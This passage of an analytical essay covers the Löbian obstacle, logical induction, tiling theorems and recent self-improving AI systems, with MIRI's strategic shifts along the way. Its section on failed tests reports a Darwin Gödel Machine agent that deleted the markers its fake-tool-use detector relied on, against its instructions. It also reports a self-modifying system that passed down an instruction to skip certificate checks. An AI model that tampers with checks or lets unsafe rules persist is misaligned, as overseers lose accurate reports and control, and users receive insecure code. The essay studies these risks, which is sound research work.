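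The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed-point theorem from topology and gives no way to compute P. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would not count as resolved until there was a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. If □ₐφ means "P gives φ a probability of at least 1 − a", a probabilistic version of the theorem would be that, for any a below 1, the system proves φ whenever it proves □ₐφ → φ.

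To refute it, let φ be "0 = 1" and let a be 0.9, so that □ₐφ means that P gives "0 = 1" a probability of at least 0.1. The system can disprove "0 = 1" and prove that P gives it a probability below 0.1. It therefore disproves □ₐφ, and since a false statement implies anything, it proves □ₐφ → φ, but it does not prove φ. This argument fails for an ordinary theory because the theory would have to prove that it never proves "0 = 1", which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

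The usual proof of Löb's theorem also fails for a probabilistic reasoner. The proof relies on the fact that if a theory proves something, it can prove that it does. A probabilistic reasoner can only be sure of its own probabilities to within some margin, which can be arbitrarily small, but the proof works only if the margin is zero.

Armstrong's counterexample uses a sentence that the system can already refute. An agent judging a successor must infer "this is probably true" from "my successor is confident of this" for claims the agent has not settled. The failure of Löb's theorem removes one barrier to that inference but does not by itself allow the agent to make it.

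Some of the old difficulties also come back. P satisfies the reflection principle for each sentence, but a contradiction follows if P is certain of the principle as a general statement about itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows more strongly that if P satisfies the principle, it cannot give any positive probability to the general statement that it is coherent and obeys an internal version of the principle. The post came from an attempt to build a reasoner that would start with a little confidence in its own reflection and gain more by repeated updating, and the result ruled out that plan.

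*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the paradox also returns in a close relative of Christiano's logic. Each agent in an endless sequence has to press a button unless it is certain that a later one will. The only consistent outcome is that every agent is certain, so none of them has to press it. In a discussion of the post, one participant pointed out that this cannot happen if the sequence is finite, and found it hard to take infinite cases seriously. Giving very late actions very little weight might also avoid the paradox. The paradox is therefore better evidence that probabilities alone do not solve MIRI's problem than that a real system would run into trouble.

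### Logical induction and trust in later beliefs

In his comments on the reviews, Soares cited MIRI's forthcoming work on logical induction as recent progress toward probabilistic reasoning that avoids the paradoxes of self-reference. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues completed it in 2016. Unlike the P of 2013, a logical inductor can run on a computer, though not efficiently. Each day it assigns probabilities to some mathematical sentences, like prices in a betting market. No efficient betting strategy must be able to make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

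The method's self-trust theorem concerns what an inductor believes today about what it will believe later. Let [φ] be 1 if the sentence φ is true and 0 if it is false. Let w be 0 if the inductor's later probability for φ is at most p, and 1 if it exceeds p by more than a small margin, with a straight line in between. Then:

*E_now([φ] · w) ≳ p · E_now(w)*

Here E_now is today's expected value, and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the days go by". Unless E_now(w) is close to zero, dividing both sides by it shows that, conditional on later giving φ a probability above p, the inductor already gives φ a probability of at least about p. Someone who trusted their future self in this way and learned that they would one day be 95% sure of a conjecture would be about 95% sure now.

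The gradual weight w handles sentences like Christiano's X. Suppose φ is "the inductor will give φ a probability below 50% on day 1,000". If the inductor learned that this probability would be exactly 50%, it should conclude that φ is false instead of adopting its future self's 50%. The theorem allows this exception while preserving the inductor's general trust in its future self, much as Christiano had proposed.

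An inductor also comes to trust formal theories. If it reasons from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, it learns to expect no contradiction in proofs of any length it can compute, but it never becomes certain of the unqualified claim that arithmetic is consistent. It can learn to trust ZFC, a stronger theory, in the same limited way. Theories in the tower could trust only weaker theories, whereas an inductor can also trust stronger ones because its trust rests on experience rather than proof. However, this is trust in a theory's consistency, which is a weaker property than soundness.

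These results all concern the long run, and the theorems set no limit on how long an inductor may take to become reliable. They also concern only an inductor's own future beliefs. But an agent deciding whether to build a successor has to judge another system's actions, and needs a theory of decision as well as a theory of belief.

### The search for a tiling theorem

The 2013 tiling results mainly covered agents that reason by proof. The abstract quoted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes only "a very crude extension" to probabilistic settings. Demski and colleagues sketched some basic results in 2025. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

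Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. One version of UDT chooses a response to every possible situation in a single calculation. If its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every plan that includes self-modification there is a plan without it that leads to the same behaviour. But this agent makes all its decisions at once, so it never faces the problem that Vingean reflection is about, which is how to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

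The other version decides one situation at a time, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red too, although two greens would be better. Such an agent could gain by modifying itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude these cases. Demski and colleagues first exclude them by assuming, in effect, that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

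Their most informative theorem uses five narrower assumptions:

- Forcing a future response through self-modification is worth exactly as much as giving that response anyway.
- Each self-modification changes the response to one situation only, and cannot set off further modifications.
- The agent knows the rule by which it will decide, though it need not know what it will decide.
- The agent is certain that its best choice in one situation stays the best when it also takes its choice in another into account.
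- The agent expects its future choice to turn out at least as well as the best available option.

Demski and colleagues are uneasy about the last assumption, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also point out that the proof relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about its own expectations. Christiano's 2013 logic could give this reasoning a firmer basis, but it is not computationally feasible.

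Given the five assumptions, the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. The theorem is about an agent leaving its own later decisions alone, which is easier than approving a more capable successor.

Logical induction looks like the natural way to make these agents realistic, but by itself it has not produced a tiling theorem. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. UDT also has to consider every belief state the agent might reach. At any moment the inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of these sentences, so the inductor has no probability for it. Sam Eisenstat proposed an extension that deals with the second problem. Demski and colleagues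 conjectured that further conditions would yield a good theorem, but they had not proved one.

### Trained networks

Löb's theorem does not apply directly to a trained neural network, because the network does not act only on what some fixed theory proves. The positive results do not apply to it either. No program can compute the coherent P of 2013, and nobody has shown that a network's probabilities satisfy the no-exploitation condition of logical induction. A network is also not known to maximize the expected value of a fixed utility function or to know its own decision rule, as the agents in *Understanding Trust* must. Christiano's argument needs a network that shares our values and estimates the value of its successors without predictable error, and training is not known to guarantee either. A network could fail all of these conditions and still judge its successors well, but the theorems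 would not explain why.

The restriction on self-modification fits networks especially badly, because retraining changes a network's responses to a vast number of situations at once, while the theorem allows a change to only one. Demski and colleagues think that researchers can loosen this restriction considerably, but expect some limit to remain in any realistic theorem about agents that learn. An agent cannot fully learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because some of the consequences are always still to come. Christiano's agent, which trusts itself because of its track record, faces the same limit.

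## Do MIRI's 2020 change of direction and today's self-improving systems support the skeptics?

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research its leaders had been most excited about had largely failed. That research was not the work on the Löbian obstacle, so the announcement was not a concession to the skeptics.

### What MIRI gave up

MIRI began the failed programme in 2017, the year of Dewey's assessment, and kept most of it unpublished. Soares said it aimed to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train neural networks. At the end of 2019, MIRI thought it was making steady progress but found the concrete results disappointing.

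A year later, MIRI (2020) reported that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", and that he did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the field or flaws in the underlying theory. Part of the trouble, he thought, was that the work was going too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments.

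Agent foundations was separate from the research directions MIRI had begun in 2017. A MIRI employee explained at the time that the institute was scaling back those directions and was still working on agent foundations. The December update also described new public work on agent foundations, such as Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which model ways to divide the world into an agent and its environment. It did not mention the Löbian obstacle. MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from others, so they had not been persuaded by the skeptics' alternatives.

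The failure does weaken another part of MIRI's case, the hope that basic research could change which kind of transformative AI comes first. The 2017 programme was a direct attempt to do that, and its leaders concluded that they could not finish it in time. This is limited evidence, since it was one attempt by an institute that spent about $7.4 million on all its activities in 2020. Outsiders cannot judge whether a better-run attempt would have succeeded, because they have not seen most of the work. But a theory of AI that does not use gradient descent has little practical value if everyone keeps building AI with gradient descent.

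### The end of agent foundations at MIRI

MIRI did give up its agent-foundations team four years later. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute's new top priority was public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to a long halt to frontier AI development. It still supported some technical research.

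In June 2024 MIRI announced that the team, which included Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored it, but rapid progress in AI had made them doubt that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered keeping the researchers as a separately funded group under its legal umbrella but decided against it. In the discussion that followed, a MIRI staff member wrote that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that it was still good that the research existed. Someone who was helping the researchers find a new sponsor thought they would do better outside an organisation that no longer believed in their work.

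The change was hard on the people involved. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported being out of work for over a month, after losing much of the year's research time to the decision and then to job and grant applications. Demski published *Understanding Trust* with two colleagues in 2025, so research on tiling continued after the team left MIRI. ALTER (2024), an Israeli research organisation, reported that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel, who had worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. MIRI had featured the theory in its 2020 update.

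MIRI's 2024 decision supports the skeptics more than its 2020 one does, because its leaders, like Open Philanthropy in 2016, preferred to back other work. But the reason they gave was a shortage of time. They did not say that the problems were unimportant or that trained systems would avoid them.

A MIRI employee, speaking personally in comments under a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), also denied that the rise of deep learning undermined the institute's general argument about AI risk. The employee called the agent-foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and wrote that whether advanced AI would come from deep learning or from hand-written symbolic programs "was never a crux". In the employee's view, the danger depends on how powerful the system is and how precisely people can specify its goals, and deep learning makes the goals harder to specify because nobody designs the system's inner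 workings. This position on the danger of AI is coherent, but it doesn't show that a theory of proof-based agents helps with trained ones. A person can accept it and still agree with the skeptics about the Löbian obstacle.

### Two ways to accept a modification

Fallenstein predicted in 2013 that a self-improving AI would probably check its rewrites with something close to formal proof. The Gödel machine is the purest design of this kind. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment and a utility function. It looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

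If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still find a better rewrite later. A proof that it should rewrite now therefore shows that waiting is not worthwhile, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove to be one, and a real machine must also ignore any whose proof would take more time or memory than it has. This did not trouble Schmidhuber, who argued that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either".

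But people routinely improve software without such proofs, and later researchers have automated the process. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's aim of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with experiments. They thought that most changes can't, in practice, be proven beneficial. Even a tool for running tests, for example, may help or confuse a coding agent, depending on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained.

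Their system starts with one coding agent, a small program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few offspring. The chosen agent studies the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks, starting with ten and using more if it does well. It discards versions that do not run or can no longer edit code, and archives the rest.

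A version can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. This was useful, because the best agent on one benchmark descended from two such versions. Zhang and colleagues therefore demand much less of each change than Schmidhuber did, and rely on the search as a whole to find improvements.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains were smaller when the original agent made all the modifications or when the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive. Some of the improvement carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one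 solved 59.5%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine never runs into the Löbian obstacle, partly because it doesn't use proofs and partly because none of its agents has to decide whether to trust a successor's judgment. A fixed outer program, which the agents cannot modify, tests and selects them. Their underlying language model also stays the same, and only the tools around it improve. The experiment is good evidence that programs can improve themselves without proof-based self-trust, but much weaker evidence about Vingean reflection, where the successor is more capable than whatever approves it.

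Later systems have begun to relax these limits. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe a Huxley Gödel Machine, which estimates how well a version's descendants will do, and a Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its evaluators along with its agents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find that practical systems have consistently replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical estimates. So far, then, Fallenstein's prediction has not come true, but Fallenstein had in mind an AI far more capable than the Darwin Gödel Machine and a series of rewrites far longer than its 80.

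### When the tests go wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave their system a task unrelated to coding scores. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result without running the tool. They asked the system to stop this, and scored each agent with a function that detected fake tool use by looking for markers the program recorded whenever it really used a tool.

One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions forbade changing them. The detector therefore found nothing, while the model went on inventing results. Another agent reached 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. The agents could not see the detection code during this experiment, and such cheating was more frequent when they could.

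The experiment weakens Christiano's case for relying on ordinary engineering checks, because that case assumed there would generally be no adversary looking for gaps in them. A search that tries many modifications and favours high scores can act like one, even if no agent in it intends to deceive anyone.

A bad modification can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can modify its own improvement procedure. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks that rewarded ignoring the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The system then added a standing instruction to skip the check. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on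 clean tasks.

This is the kind of inherited error that worried Fallenstein, and it appeared in a learned system with no theorem prover. But the Löbian obstacle did not cause it. The system accepted a bad change because its tests rewarded the change, whereas an agent facing the obstacle rejects good changes because it cannot prove them safe. A theory of self-trust would help here only if it also showed designers which evidence to trust. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise their own improvement procedures focus more on capability gains than on whether safety constraints survive and people can still intervene.

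### New theorems about self-improvement

Two papers from 2026 return to the mathematics. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study whether a "gate", an automatic procedure that must accept or reject each proposed update, can accept every real improvement and nothing else. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise.

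They prove that no such gate exists. Suppose there were one, and the current program scored 0. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability, lets someone write an update that runs the gate on its own code and then makes the gate's verdict wrong. If the gate accepts the update, the update outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the update outputs 1 and is an improvement. Similar arguments rule out a procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and a gate that uses randomness and errs at most a third of the time.

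Unlike Löb's theorem, this result covers learned gates as well as logical ones, because it applies to any program that always gives an answer. But it requires the gate to be right about every possible program, including one written to defeat it, which is far more than engineers need. Moser and colleagues state that useful gates can exist in restricted settings. If the gate considers a limited number of proposals and runs each for a limited time, it can try them all. The self-defeating update then fails because it would have to run the whole gate within its own time limit, and the gate takes longer than that.

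The time limits on tests cause a different problem, which doesn't involve self-reference. For example, a program might solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to finish any within the limit, so its measured score is 0. An update makes it solve one task quickly and stop solving another. The measured score rises to 1 while the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, both scores are 5, even though each update did raise the score that the gate measured. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

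They mention the Löbian obstacle only as related work. In their terms, a Gödel machine is a gate that never accepts a bad update but misses infinitely many good ones. They can say it never accepts a bad one because they assume, from outside, that its proof system is sound. Their theorems do not address MIRI's question of how an agent that uses the system could justify that assumption from inside.

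Zhang, Yuan and Zhang give the obstacle a larger role, as one of two formal barriers to self-improvement. They define a program that contains a full description of itself, simulates its own behaviour for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified version. They prove that some sequence of modifications can turn such a program into any other program. No safety rule written into its code is therefore guaranteed to survive, and lasting protection has to come from outside the program. However, their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything, and a program with a selective evaluator might never take the steps that remove the rule. They conclude that existing evidence does not show that current language models meet their definition.

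They avoid the Löbian obstacle by requiring only approximate trust in a successor, over the same limited number of steps. None of their theorems shows how reliable that trust is, or what happens when the steps run out. They do prove that one version of their program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine and shares its guarantee of optimality, if its axioms are consistent and someone can state its utility function formally. But the guarantee does not cover the program that avoids the obstacle. The version it does cover accepts a change only with a proof, so it faces the difficulty that Fallenstein and Soares found in a similar design.

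### Cheaper proofs

Soares had agreed with one of Open Philanthropy's advisers that developers would probably be unable to prove strong claims about their AI systems. Muehlhauser's objection that such proofs take too much human labour is now much weaker, as Fallenstein expected, because by 2026 AI systems could write long computer-checked proofs with a fraction of the labour previously needed.

How much this changes depends on what the proofs are about. In mathematics, the statement to prove is exact from the start. Moser and colleagues, for example, published their three main theorems with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But those theorems cover all programs of a certain kind and do not establish whether a particular update to a particular model is safe.

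Conventional software is a more promising case because engineers can often say precisely what it must do. When proofs are easy to produce, it is more realistic to require one with every update, as in Fallenstein and Kumar's example of an operating system. The Löbian obstacle could then arise in practice if an update changes the mechanism that checks later updates, but their method already handles that case.

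A trained network is also a program, and one can prove facts about its arithmetic. The facts that matter for safety are harder to state because they concern how the network will respond to people, other software and situations that nobody has described in advance. A Gödel machine needs axioms for all of this before it can prove anything useful, and more efficient proof search does not supply them. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, even a valid proof is not a reliable guide to what the network will do. The premise that Soares shared with the adviser therefore still holds for trained networks, though it is weaker for the ordinary software around them.

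Even where a suitable statement exists, its proof may be too long. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a rule that an AI must attach a safety proof before it acts. The proofs are quick to check, but the rule also blocks safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity. If proofs took less computation, the limit could be higher, but there would still be a limit. The paper also considers restricting the system to a small, fixed set of modifications, which avoids the paper's impossibility result but gives up some capacity for self-improvement. Steinhardt's finite scheme of 2013 involved a similar trade-off.

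Researchers have also built self-modifying agents that write formal proofs. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), Lean checked the finished proofs, but to find out whether a new version of the agent was a better prover, the experimenters had to run the versions and compare how many problems each solved. The version with the best success rate on held-out problems had a setting that was supposed to make it verify intermediate steps separately, but it never did so.
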